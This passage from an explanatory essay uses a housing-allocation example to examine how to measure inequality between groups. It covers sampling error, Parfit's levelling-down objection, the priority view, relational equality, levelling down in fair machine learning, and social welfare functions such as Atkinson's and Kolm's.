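In B, p is 0.2 and G is −1, so the between-group part is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. Everyone within each group gives the same rating, so the within-group part is zero. In D the between-group part is again 0.16, but the vulnerable tenants are each four points from their group's average. Their group therefore has a variance of 16, which contributes 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the total is 3.36. The gap accounts for all of the inequality in B and about 5% in D.

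Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply the same idea to algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They give each person a benefit of 0 if the algorithm wrongly turns them down, 1 if it decides correctly and 2 if it wrongly approves them. They then calculate an inequality index (in one version, half the variance of these benefits divided by the square of their average) and split it into a between-group and a within-group part. They prove that choosing an algorithm only to minimise inequality between groups increases overall inequality, unless the algorithm with the least overall inequality also has the least inequality between groups. In tests on income and reoffending data, they found that existing methods for removing group differences could address only a small fraction of the inequality and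 could increase the rest.

A housing office could make the same mistake. Starting from B, suppose it moves one vulnerable tenant to a home she rates 10 and the other to a home she rates 4. The vulnerable group's average is now 7, the same as the others', so the gap has closed, and the total has risen from 68 to 70. But the variance has risen from 0.16 to 1.8, and the second tenant's rating has fallen from 6 to 4.

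Harper, Ruder and colleagues describe the same problem for pollution. If the worst exposure is in a few hot spots, a regulator could lower a low-income group's average risk by the same amount either by cleaning up the hot spots or by improving the air slightly for the whole group. Both policies would shrink the gap equally, but people in the hot spots would gain far more from the first.

#### Smaller groups

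One remedy is to divide the groups further. Speicher and colleagues show that the between-group part never shrinks when an evaluator adds another characteristic, such as gender to race. Suppose the tenant who rates her home 2 in D uses a wheelchair and the one who rates hers 10 doesn't. With separate groups for wheelchair users, other vulnerable tenants and everyone else, the between-group part rises from 0.16 to the full 3.36. If the evaluator keeps dividing, every person ends up in a group of one, and the group measure becomes the individual measure that Murray, Gakidou and Frenk wanted. In this respect, their dispute with Braveman, Krieger and Lynch is about how far to divide the groups.

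The split gives little weight to a small vulnerable group, however badly off its members are. If one person in a hundred is vulnerable and the gap is −5, the between-group part of the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25. If a fifth of the population is vulnerable, the same gap gives 4. An evaluator concerned about a small group should therefore keep the gap and add the lowest rating in each group, or the share of each group below some minimum rating such as 4. In D, half of the vulnerable tenants would fall below that minimum, compared with none in B.

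### Sampling error

The ten tenants are the whole population of the example, so there is no question of whom the survey missed. Most evaluators have only a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another. If the ratings in both groups have a standard deviation of s, and the sample contains v vulnerable people and w others, it is

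standard error = s × √(1/v + 1/w)

Suppose an office surveys 10 vulnerable tenants and 41 others, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the gap is 2 × √(1/10 + 1/41), or about 0.7. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A gap of −1 would have an interval from about −2.4 to +0.4, so the vulnerable tenants could be well behind the others or slightly ahead.

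Surveying more of the other tenants would hardly help. Even with thousands of them, the standard error would still be over 0.6, because ten vulnerable tenants are too few to estimate their own average precisely. Halving the error would take four times as many people in both groups, or 40 vulnerable tenants and 164 others. Because smaller groups give less precise averages, an evaluator who expects to report on wheelchair users should survey more of them than their share of the population would suggest. The total must then be weighted to correct for this, or wheelchair users will count too heavily in it.

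The uncertainty is greater when the evaluator compares two policies. If each policy has its own sample of 10 and 41, the standard error of the change in the gap is 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point, so a 1.5-point fall in the gap could easily be due to chance. It is better to have the same people rate both policies and to use each person's change. If those changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error falls to about 0.35.

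Chance also makes unsigned gaps too big. If two groups were equally satisfied and the gap between them had a standard error of 0.7, the signed gap would average zero over many surveys, but the unsigned gap would average almost 0.6. The problem gets worse when an evaluator compares the best group with the worst, which Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor mention as an option for groups with no natural order, such as regions. If ten regions were equally satisfied and each regional average had a standard error of 0.5, the top region would still score about 1.5 points above the bottom one on average. The WHO's software for measuring health inequality calculates a 95% confidence interval for every measure it offers, and a housing evaluation should report one next to the gap.

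Random variation can also make a policy look successful. Suppose all ten tenants are equally satisfied, but their ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the office calls the two lowest raters vulnerable, they will be about 1.6 points behind the others on average. At the next survey they will probably give ordinary ratings and the gap will disappear, whatever the office has done. An office that wants to define the vulnerable group by low satisfaction should use one survey to choose the group and a second, also before the policy starts, to measure the initial gap.

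## Closing the gap by making people worse off

Anyone who judges fairness by the gap alone must prefer allocation C to allocation A, even though moving from A to C is levelling down and helps nobody. If the other eight tenants also fell from 4 to 3, the gap would be zero and everyone would be as badly housed as Maria.

Hardly anyone would call closing the gap by making people worse off a good policy. But philosophers disagree about whether it would be good in even one respect, and the answer affects how much a narrower gap is worth.

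### Parfit's objection

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) distinguishes two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, whoever the people are and however it came about. Deontic egalitarians see an injustice only where someone has acted wrongly. If a gust of wind scatters goods unevenly just as we are about to share them out equally, a telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them, but a deontic egalitarian may not, because nobody has acted wrongly.

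The levelling-down objection applies to telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, removing inequality is an improvement in one way, even when a natural disaster removes it by ruining the better-off and helps no one. Blinding everyone who can see would also be good in one way, although it would do nothing for people who are already blind. Many people find that impossible to believe.

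Parfit compares this with a case where the loss does help someone. In his example, people are always born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted twin to the blind one. Parfit is inclined to think this would be justified, so he isn't objecting to taking things from the better-off. His objection is that levelling down does no good at all. Most egalitarians also think levelling down would be wrong, because they care about how well people live as well as about equality, but they count the greater equality as a gain that the harm outweighs.

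An evaluator who counts every reduction in the gap as more fairness agrees with the telic egalitarians, perhaps without meaning to. By this measure, C is fairer than A, though its total satisfaction is much lower. If the objection is right, C is no fairer than A.

Deontic egalitarians escape the objection but have to give up some widely shared judgements. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Many of us prefer the second, although its average is lower. A deontic egalitarian can't say it is better, because nobody caused the inequality by acting wrongly.

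### Better for nobody, but better in one respect?

The objection seems to rest on the general premise that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Temkin calls this premise the Slogan and rejects it in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*.

In one of Larry Temkin's cases, sinners live better than saints in the afterlife. Suppose the saints do exactly as well as they deserve, and the sinners could do either badly or extremely well. If the sinners do extremely well, that is better for them and no worse for the saints, but most people still think that something about it is bad.

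In another case, adapted from Parfit, a generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they wait, they will have different children. The children born under the wasteful policy have poorer lives, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy isn't worse for them. Most people still think the wasteful policy is worse.

Someone could defend the Slogan by claiming that injustice is always bad for somebody, even if that person never notices. Temkin points out that an egalitarian could then say the same about inequality, and the Slogan would no longer count against equality.

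Parfit doesn't rest his case on the Slogan, which he thinks has less force than the levelling-down objection and can't strengthen it. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, also argues that the objection rests on a different premise from the one Temkin rejects. The remaining disagreement is about the cases themselves. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where half are, because it is unfair for some people to be blind through no fault of their own. He doesn't think anyone should be blinded, since equality is only one of the things that matter. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

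#### How much weight equality can have

Parfit calls people moderate egalitarians if they think that levelling down is good in one way but never good on balance. He shows that equality can still outweigh a higher total for them. They prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, since nobody loses. But they can prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the total is lower when everyone has 100.

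Suppose an evaluator of the housing allocations subtracts w points from the total for each point of the gap. Allocation A then scores 70 − 5w, B scores 68 − w and C scores 38 − w. B beats A if w is above 0.5, but C beats A only if w is above 8. If w is between 0.5 and 8, the evaluator would choose B over A, accepting a lower total to help the vulnerable tenants, but would not choose C over A.

The upper limit on w equals the number of people in the better-off group. Lowering the satisfaction of the other eight tenants by one point each reduces total satisfaction by eight points and narrows the gap by one. If only two people were better off, lowering each by one point would reduce the total by two and still narrow the gap by one, so w would have to be below 2. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that the objection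 restricts even egalitarians who also value other things, at least on one way of measuring inequality. Anyone who denies that levelling down can be better on balance has to keep the weight on equality low.

Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a theory that is implausible about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdict is sensible. The evaluator who sets w at 4 and chooses A still has to say that the smaller gap in C counts in C's favour.

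#### Equality of what is available

Thomas Christiano gives a different answer, which Weber (2014) summarises in *Prioritarianism*. He argues that there is no point in wanting people to have equal amounts of something unless more of it is better than less. Equality at a low level is therefore a poor kind of equality, and levelling down isn't an improvement even in egalitarian terms.

In the version he developed with Will Braynen, the ideal is an equal division of as much welfare as the best available option contains, and justice depends on how close a distribution comes to that ideal. Among A, B, C and D, allocation A has the highest average, so the ideal is for all ten tenants to be at 7. A simple way to measure the distance from the ideal is to add up how far people fall short of 7. The total shortfall is 8 points in A, 2 in B, 32 in C and 5 in D, so B is closest to the ideal and C is by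 far the furthest from it. Lowering someone's welfare can never reduce the total shortfall, so levelling down never counts as an improvement on this measure.

A critic could say that this measure combines concerns for welfare and equality and calls the result equality. That may not bother an evaluator, who needs a measure that behaves well. A bigger practical problem is that the ideal depends on the list of options. Adding an option with an average of 9 would increase every tenant's shortfall, although no home had changed.

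### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit proposed another way to avoid the objection, which he called the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compared being badly off to being at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. In the same way, an extra point of satisfaction for Maria matters more because she is at 3, and it would matter just as much if Tom didn't exist.

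Parfit starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would help the disabled child, while moving to a suburb would help the healthy child by a greater amount. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and described this as a decision in favour of equality. Parfit doubts that equality explains the urgency, since helping the disabled child would surely be just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling.

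On this view, a policy that only makes people worse off has nothing in its favour. The view also allows the evaluator to stop measuring the gap separately, because the weight of each gain or loss already depends on how well off the person affected is. Formulas that weight gains and losses this way belong with the methods for combining the total and the gap.

The priority view doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and Parfit says we have to use our judgement. It also doesn't settle whether "worse off" refers to people's whole lives or to their situation now. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The poor have worse lives overall, but the sick are worse off at the moment. A housing office faces the same question when a family that has always been comfortable suddenly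 becomes homeless.

#### What the priority view leaves out

Temkin thinks the priority view is plausible, but not as an account of equality. Suppose one group goes from 10 to 1,000 and another from 20 to 2,000. Everyone is far better off, and the change may well be good overall. But the gap between the groups has grown from 10 to 1,000, and under the priority view this does not count against the change.

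He also argues that the priority view shares the feature that was supposed to discredit equality. It can rank B above A even though the tenants' total satisfaction is lower in B. The extra value it gives to helping the worst-off is a moral value, beyond what the help is worth to them. Anyone who accepts values of that kind can't reject equality just because it isn't good for anybody.

Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, goes further and argues that the priority view is just as open to the levelling-down objection. Roughly, he counts one outcome as better than another in some respect if it would be better overall when the two differ only in that respect. When two outcomes have the same total, the priority view prefers the more equal one. By Brown's test, its supporters must therefore agree that a levelled-down outcome is better in respect of equality.

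Ingmar Persson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When the better-off lose satisfaction, they lose the points with the least moral value, so the average value of the remaining points rises. If the value of a rating is its square root, Allocation A's 70 points are worth about 26.1, or 0.37 each. With everyone at 3, the 30 remaining points are worth about 17.3, or 0.58 each.

Weber gives the same answer to both arguments. A levelled-down population might also have a greater average height, but that doesn't matter to anyone who doesn't value height. Supporters of the priority view value the total of the weighted benefits, which falls from 26.1 to 17.3. They don't value equality or the average worth of a point for its own sake. This seems right as a defence of the priority view, but it doesn't show that egalitarians are wrong to value equality.

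#### One person's risks and many people's claims

Weber sets out a different objection from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). A healthy young woman will soon develop one of two conditions, with equal probability. One would leave her bedridden, and the other would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres. Doctors can treat only one, and must choose before they know which she will get. Treatment for the severe condition would still leave her needing help to sit up, while treatment for the mild one would restore her to full health. She is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too.

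Now suppose there is a group of people, half of whom will develop the severe condition and half the other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should treat the severe condition, because the people who will develop it have a stronger claim than the others. The priority view implies that the stranger should treat the severe condition in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that it ignores the difference between a trade-off within one life and a trade-off between people, the same complaint Rawls made against utilitarianism.

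Martin O'Neill replies that the woman's indifference shows only what the treatments are worth to her, not their moral value. *In Defence of the Priority View* argues that the priority view plausibly responds to the separateness of persons, and that at most it neglects the unity of a single life. That need not count against it as a view about justice between people. The disagreement matters less to an evaluator than it might seem, because housing and health policies usually affect many people, and both sides favour the worse-off in such cases. It does matter when a doctor or an official makes a risky choice for one person.

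Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, shows that under risk the priority view can also recommend an act that increases inequality, lowers the total and is worse for everyone in prospect. In an example that again uses square roots, one scheme tosses a coin to decide whether Maria and Tom both end up at 1 or both at 9, while another gives Maria 4 and Tom 4.9 for certain. The coin toss gives each of them an expected satisfaction of 5 and always leaves them equal. But the expected sum of their square roots is 4, against about 4.2 for the unequal scheme, so the priority view picks the unequal scheme.

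A defender could say it is reasonable to avoid a result in which both people are at 1. Another option is to apply the extra weight to each person's expected satisfaction, which would favour the coin toss here. But this would treat a fair lottery for one good flat as equal to two decent flats with the same expected satisfaction, and give no weight to whoever loses.

The debate continues. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (O'Brien, 2026) discusses a case of Otsuka's that seems to favour the priority view, because that view can explain why one outcome is better than another and egalitarianism apparently can't.

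### Gaps that show how people treat one another

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks egalitarians are wrong to focus on comparing how much people have. Weber explains in *Should Desert Replace Equality?* that Anderson sees equality as a matter of justice between people, which depends on how they stand in relation to one another. This view is often called relational equality. A caste system, for example, is wrong because some people can look down on others or order them about. Unequal incomes may cause this or result from it, but equal incomes wouldn't end it.

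Suppose the two vulnerable tenants in allocation B are a point behind because their flats are slightly smaller. In another building with the same ratings, the vulnerable tenants are a point behind because the manager makes them use a back entrance. The gap is −1 in both buildings, but only the second case involves disrespect. A relational egalitarian would see the gap as a reason to find out how the office treats its tenants, rather than try to minimise it.

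This view clearly explains why some levelling down is worse than wasteful. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to keep its public swimming pools closed after it had shut them to avoid desegregation. With no city pools open to anyone, the measured gap in access between Black and White residents would have been zero, even though the city had shown Black residents that it would rather have no pools than shared ones.

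Relational egalitarians can also support some losses for the better-off that look like levelling down. Parfit accepts that inequality can have harmful effects, such as putting some people in the power of others or damaging their self-respect. If a few tenants control the committee that allocates repairs, taking away their control may leave every flat as it was and still make the other tenants better off. Taking from the better-off can also help others when the value of a good depends on how much other people have. For example, removing Tom's unfair head start on a waiting list moves Maria up. *Priority and Position* argues that a concern for people's absolute well-being is enough to justify equal shares of such goods. Since the worse-off gain, these changes aren't levelling down in Parfit's sense, but a survey that asks only about flats could make them look that way.

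### Evidence from machine learning

Researchers who build automated decision systems have encountered levelling down in practice. Many define fairness as a small gap between groups in some measure of performance, then adjust the system until the gap is small enough.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, examined how reducing the difference between groups affects each group's welfare. They studied systems that accept or reject people, as a lender does, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who were accepted. They used a support vector machine, which separates acceptances from rejections with a straight boundary. It had to fit past data as closely as possible while staying below a limit on how strongly group membership was associated with distance from the boundary. Hu and Chen then tightened the limit and tracked which people moved from one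 side of the boundary to the other.

They proved that whenever the limit affects the result, some tightening leaves neither group better off and can leave one worse off. In some cases, a tighter limit makes both groups worse off. They demonstrated the effect on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. For instance, a lender might accept 60% of one group and 40% of the other before the limit is tightened, and 45% and 38% afterward. The difference falls from 20 points to 7, but both groups are worse off. This can happen because the limit applies only to the difference between the groups' acceptance rates.

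The result shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. It also assumes that everyone benefits from being accepted. A borrower who can't afford a loan may be better off without it, so a lower acceptance rate could be an improvement.

Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). Existing fairness methods narrowed the differences between groups by lowering accuracy for all of them, especially the groups on which the classifier had been most accurate. The researchers also improved results for the disadvantaged groups by adding adapted training images, so narrowing the gap did not require levelling down.

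*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces the problem to what researchers measure. A designer can close a gap by making the system better for the disadvantaged group or worse for the advantaged one, and both changes improve a measure of the gap. The paper calls the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because few designers set out to treat equality as the only value.

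In cancer screening, the important measure is often recall, the share of people with cancer whom the system identifies. Overall accuracy can mislead, since a system that never reports cancer is over 99% accurate if fewer than 1% of people have it. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with cancer, and we compare four screening systems.

| System | Cancers found in group 1 | Cancers found in group 2 | Difference | Cancers missed |
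|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Group 1 lowered to match | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Both moved to the same rate | 78 | 78 | 0 | 44 |
| At least 80 in each group | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |

Lowering group 1's detection rate to match group 2's leaves 20 more people with an undetected cancer and benefits nobody in group 2. The third system is harder to judge, because it finds eight more cancers in group 2 and misses twelve more in group 1. If the clinic can examine only a fixed number of people and has moved appointments from group 1 to group 2, the loss in group 1 makes the gain in group 2 possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making one group worse off when doing so doesn't help the other.

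They recommend setting a minimum rate for every group, as in the last row, instead of requiring equal rates. A designer then has to improve performance for any group below the minimum. The drawbacks are that a system that detects more cancers usually raises more false alarms, and that someone has to choose the minimum. A minimum of 80 also doesn't by itself stop a designer from lowering group 1 from 90 to 80, so the evaluator should still compare each group with its starting point.

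Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down could sometimes be justified, but find that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to show that it is. They also describe harms that performance figures don't measure. Making a system worse for others on a group's account may stigmatize the group, and people who lose for no one's benefit have less reason to feel solidarity with that group.

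### Checking who gained and who lost

An evaluator can detect levelling down by reporting each group's average before and after the policy, along with the gap. The change in the signed gap is the change in the vulnerable group's average minus the change in the others' average, so different changes in the averages can produce the same change in the gap, as the next table shows. All the changes start from allocation A, where the averages are 3 and 8. Allocations E and F are new.

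| Allocation | Vulnerable average | Others' average | Change in gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 4 − 0 = +4 | 78 |
| B | 3 → 6 | 8 → 7 | 3 − (−1) = +4 | 68 |
| E | 3 → 5 | 8 → 6 | 2 − (−2) = +4 | 58 |
| C | 3 → 3 | 8 → 4 | 0 − (−4) = +4 | 38 |

The gap moves from −5 to −1 in all four cases. The change comes entirely from gains to the vulnerable tenants in F and entirely from losses to the others in C. An evaluator who reports only the gap would report the same success in all four.

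Comparing before and after doesn't catch every kind of waste. Allocation E looks like ordinary redistribution because it raises the vulnerable tenants by two points and lowers the others by two, but if the office could have chosen B, both groups would have been a point better off than in E. The evaluator should also compare the options with each other, and mark any option if another is better for one group and no worse for the other. By this test, F is better than all the other options if it is really available.

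Averages can also hide individual losses. For example, one vulnerable tenant would drop from 3 to 2 in a move from A to D. The evaluator should therefore report how many people in each group gained and lost, as well as the largest loss. If the data come from a sample, the evaluator should also report a confidence interval for each group's change.

Comparing satisfaction before and after the policy may also be misleading. Suppose rents rise across the city, and without the policy the averages would have fallen from 3 for vulnerable tenants and 8 for the others to 2 and 6. With the policy they are 3 and 6. This looks like levelling down compared with last year, because the vulnerable tenants have gained nothing and the others have lost two points. But the policy has raised the vulnerable tenants' average by a point from what it would have been, without lowering the others' average. The office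 can estimate the averages without the policy by surveying similar tenants it didn't cover, or by phasing it in and surveying the tenants who are still waiting.

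## Combining the total and the gap in one decision

The housing office still has to choose an allocation once it knows who gained and who lost. A has the highest total, but B and D have smaller gaps. The office can report both numbers and let someone else choose, maximise the total within a limit on the gap, or subtract a penalty for the gap from the total. It can also replace both numbers with a single social welfare function that responds to inequality.

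### Showing both numbers

Reporting the total and the gap side by side at least rules out some options. B has the same gap as C and a total 30 points higher, so nobody who cares only about these two numbers would choose C. Economists call the options that remain the frontier, which here consists of A, B and D. Moving from A to B narrows the gap by four points and lowers the total by two, so the total falls by half a point for each point off the gap. A decision maker can judge whether that trade is worthwhile.

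This frontier can still include an option that levels down. If the office had only A and C, both would be on the frontier, because A has the higher total and C the smaller gap. It is safer to draw the frontier from the two groups' averages, which removes C, and print the total and the gap next to each option.

The UK government leaves the choice to decision makers in this way. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new guidance asks them to consider distributional effects along with costs and benefits, risk and the public finances, and no single headline figure decides whether a proposal is good value. Until recently, decision makers seldom had the numbers they would need. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* examined 907 official benefit–cost analyses from 2016 to 2020 in the United States, the United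 Kingdom and the European Union, and found that only three calculated the net benefits for a particular group of people.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody has to say how much a narrower gap is worth. Two officials with the same figures may choose differently, and tenants can't tell whether the office treated their estate the same way it treated the last one.

### Limiting the gap

The office could instead set the largest gap it will accept, in either direction, and choose the highest total within that limit. With a limit of 5, it chooses A. With a limit of 4.9, it must drop A, leaving B and D, which tie. With a limit below 1, none of the four allocations qualifies. This rule treats a gap just inside the limit as no problem and a gap just outside it as unacceptable.

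A cap can also force the office to level down. If A and C were the only options, a cap of 2 would require the office to choose C.

Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) avoid this by reordering the steps in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. Their method chooses which American coal-fired power plants should install scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide. Wind carries each plant's pollution to many communities, so planners can't make separate decisions for poor and better-off places. The method compares communities with high and low rates of eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Within a cost limit, it first keeps only the policies under which neither group's health could improve without the other's getting worse. From these it picks the policy with the smallest difference in health benefits between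 the two groups. The team applied the method to the health records of 2.2 million people.

Given only A and C, this method would choose A. But it can still choose an allocation with a much lower total because the gap is smaller. Suppose the office can choose between A and an allocation in which the vulnerable tenants average 3.1 and the others average 4. The method keeps the new allocation because it is slightly better for the vulnerable group, then selects it because it has a smaller gap. Total satisfaction falls from 70 to 38.2, while the two vulnerable tenants each gain a tenth of a point. An office that used this method would also need a limit on how far the total may fall.

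The effect of a cap also depends on what it limits. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe a clinic that knows only which of two groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients in one group need a treatment, but only 20 of the 100 in the other do. If the clinic treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, it makes the right decision for 80 patients in each. Equalised odds, a common fairness rule, requires the two groups to have equal treatment rates among patients who need the treatment and among those who don't. Because the clinic can't tell these patients apart, the rule forces it to treat both groups at the same rate. If it treats half of each group at random, it makes the right decision for only 50 patients in each, on average. Each policy serves the two groups equally well, but the rule allows only the worse one. A cap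 on the difference in patients' satisfaction would allow both.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, propose requiring a minimum level of welfare instead of limiting inequality. In their example, one algorithm gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. An evaluator who looks only at equality prefers the first, although the second leaves four people clearly better off and gives the fifth only 0.02 less. They score each algorithm with a function that gives extra weight to low benefits, and require the score to stay above a set level. In their experiments, raising the minimum score made predictions less accurate but consistently reduced the differences in error rates between groups.

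### Subtracting a penalty

With a penalty, the evaluator decides in advance how much the gap counts against satisfaction. The evaluator chooses a number λ (lambda) and scores each allocation by its mean satisfaction minus λ times the unsigned gap. Subtracting w points from the total for each point of the gap ranks allocations the same way as setting λ to w/n, where n is the number of people.

Let p be the vulnerable group's share of the population, L its average satisfaction and m the average of everyone else. The mean is pL + (1 − p)m. While the vulnerable group is worse off, the unsigned gap is m − L, and so

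score = pL + (1 − p)m − λ(m − L) = (p + λ)L + (1 − p − λ)m

The penalty moves a weight of λ from the others' average to the vulnerable group's average. If λ is greater than 1 − p, the weight on the others becomes negative, and any gain to them lowers the score. In the housing example p is 0.2, so the limit is 0.8, which matches the earlier limit of eight points off the total.

| λ | A | B and D | C | Value of a vulnerable tenant's point, in other tenants' points |
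|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 3.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Others' points are worth nothing |
| 1 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.8 | Others' points count against the score |

At λ = 1, the score is the mean minus the gap, and C scores higher than A even though nobody is better off under C than under A. An evaluator could easily choose this formula because it looks neutral. The problem is hidden when B is available, because B scores highest and the office never has to choose between A and C.

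The last column gives the ratio of the weight on a vulnerable tenant's point, (p + λ)/p, to the weight on a point from any other tenant, (1 − p − λ)/(1 − p). At λ = 0.05 the ratio is 4/3, the same multiplier at which A and B tied when the vulnerable tenants' ratings might have been on a different scale. At λ = 0.4, which sounds modest, one point for Maria counts as much as six points for Tom. Publishing this ratio next to λ lets readers see the trade-off they are being asked to accept.

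The limit on λ depends on the size of the groups. If an office sets λ at 0.5 and later widens its definition of vulnerable from 20% to 60% of tenants, the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the office will start to reward losses to the other tenants.

Another limit applies once the vulnerable group has overtaken everyone else, because the unsigned gap is then L − m and the weight on the vulnerable group becomes p − λ. Suppose all ten tenants rate their homes 7 and λ is 0.4. If the two vulnerable tenants' ratings rise to 8, the mean rises to 7.2, but the penalty for the new gap is 0.4, so the score falls from 7 to 6.8 even though the change is a Pareto improvement. Adding λ times the signed gap to the mean avoids this, but still gives vulnerable tenants extra weight after they have pulled ahead.

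Chance makes unsigned gaps too big on average, especially in small samples, so a penalty on the unsigned gap will also tend to take more points from a policy the office tested on a small sample than from an identical one it tested on a large sample.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that it is hard to give λ a practical meaning, especially when the fairness measure has different units from satisfaction. The objection is strong against mixing a total with the Gini coefficient, which has no units. It is weaker against the gap, which is measured in points of satisfaction, but the office still has to decide whether a point for a vulnerable tenant is worth two points for anyone else, or six. No value of λ can separate B from D, because the score uses only the two group averages.

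### One score for the whole list

A social welfare function that works on the full list of ratings can give priority to badly off people without measuring a gap at all. The best-known family comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure income inequality:

W = (u₁^(1−ε) + u₂^(1−ε) + … + uₙ^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε)

The number ε (epsilon) is the degree of inequality aversion. If ε is 0, W is the total. If ε is 0.5, W is twice the sum of the square roots of the ratings. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, so the sum of the logarithms of the ratings replaces it. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. For any ε above 0, an extra point adds more to W the lower a person's rating is, as the priority view requires.

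Adding the logarithms of the ratings ranks allocations in the same order as multiplying the ratings, which gives the Nash product with a benchmark of 0. Chen and Hooker note that bargaining theorists have defended this product as the outcome of rational negotiation, but reply that even a rational bargain can be unfair if the parties start from an unfair position.

A Gini-based function starts with the total and subtracts the difference between every pair of people, divided by n:

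W = total − (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all pairs) / n

This equals the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, or equivalently a weighted sum in which the weights depend on rank. With ten tenants, the lowest rating has a weight of 1.9, the next 1.7, and so on down to 0.1 for the highest. All the weights are positive, so a gain to the best-off tenant still raises the score a little. If the evaluator doubled the penalty, the best-off tenant's weight would be −0.8, and levelling down could raise the score again.

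Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, compare these functions with one from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm:

W = (1/q) × ln(average of e^(q·uᵢ)), with q below 0

A more negative q gives more weight to the worse-off. The table uses q = −0.5.

| Function | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 70 | 68 | 38 | 68 | A |
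| Sum of square roots | 26.09 | 26.06 | 19.46 | 25.74 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 18.83 | 19.15 | 13.29 | 18.56 | B |
| Nash product, in millions | 151 | 208 | 0.6 | 115 | B |
| Gini-based | 62 | 66.4 | 36.4 | 60.8 | B |
| Kolm | 5.65 | 6.76 | 3.76 | 5.57 | B |
| Maximin | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | B |

Every function except the total ranks B above D, because one of the vulnerable tenants in D has a rating of 2. None of them ranks C above A. Maximin ranks A and C equally because their worst-off tenants are equally satisfied. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the worst-off people, then the next worst-off, and so on until the ratings differ. It ranks A above C because the third-lowest rating is 8 in A and 4 in C.

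In Atkinson's family, A scores higher than B only when the inequality aversion ε is below about 0.53. Square roots correspond to ε = 0.5, so A's lead there is small. An evaluator can make such scores easier to read by converting each one into the rating that would be just as good if every tenant had it. With logarithms, A is as good as a building where everyone has 6.6, and B is as good as one where everyone has 6.8. A's mean is 7, so by this standard inequality lowers A's value by about 0.4 points per tenant.

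#### The zero point again

Atkinson's functions and the Nash product need a meaningful zero, as the square-root example showed. Heidari and colleagues trace this requirement to their result that a continuous ranking must come from Atkinson's family if it ranks an outcome higher when everyone gains, treats people alike, ignores people whose benefits stay the same and doesn't change when everyone's benefits are multiplied by the same number. Kolm's function does not need a meaningful zero. Lowering every rating in B by three points gives C, and it lowers the Kolm score by exactly three points. But q depends on the unit, so an office that switched from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of 0 to 100 would have to divide q by ten.

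Ratings of 0 cause more trouble. If the office includes five applicants who got no home and rates each 0, the Nash product is 0 for every allocation and the logarithms are undefined. Pardeshi and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each person's average benefit by their chance of receiving it before applying the function. An applicant with a 30% chance of a home rated 8 would score 2.4. This works for an office that will hold many lettings, since applicants who miss out this year may succeed later. It is harder to defend for a single letting, because the score is the same however badly the unsuccessful applicants fare.

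#### Do these functions replace the gap?

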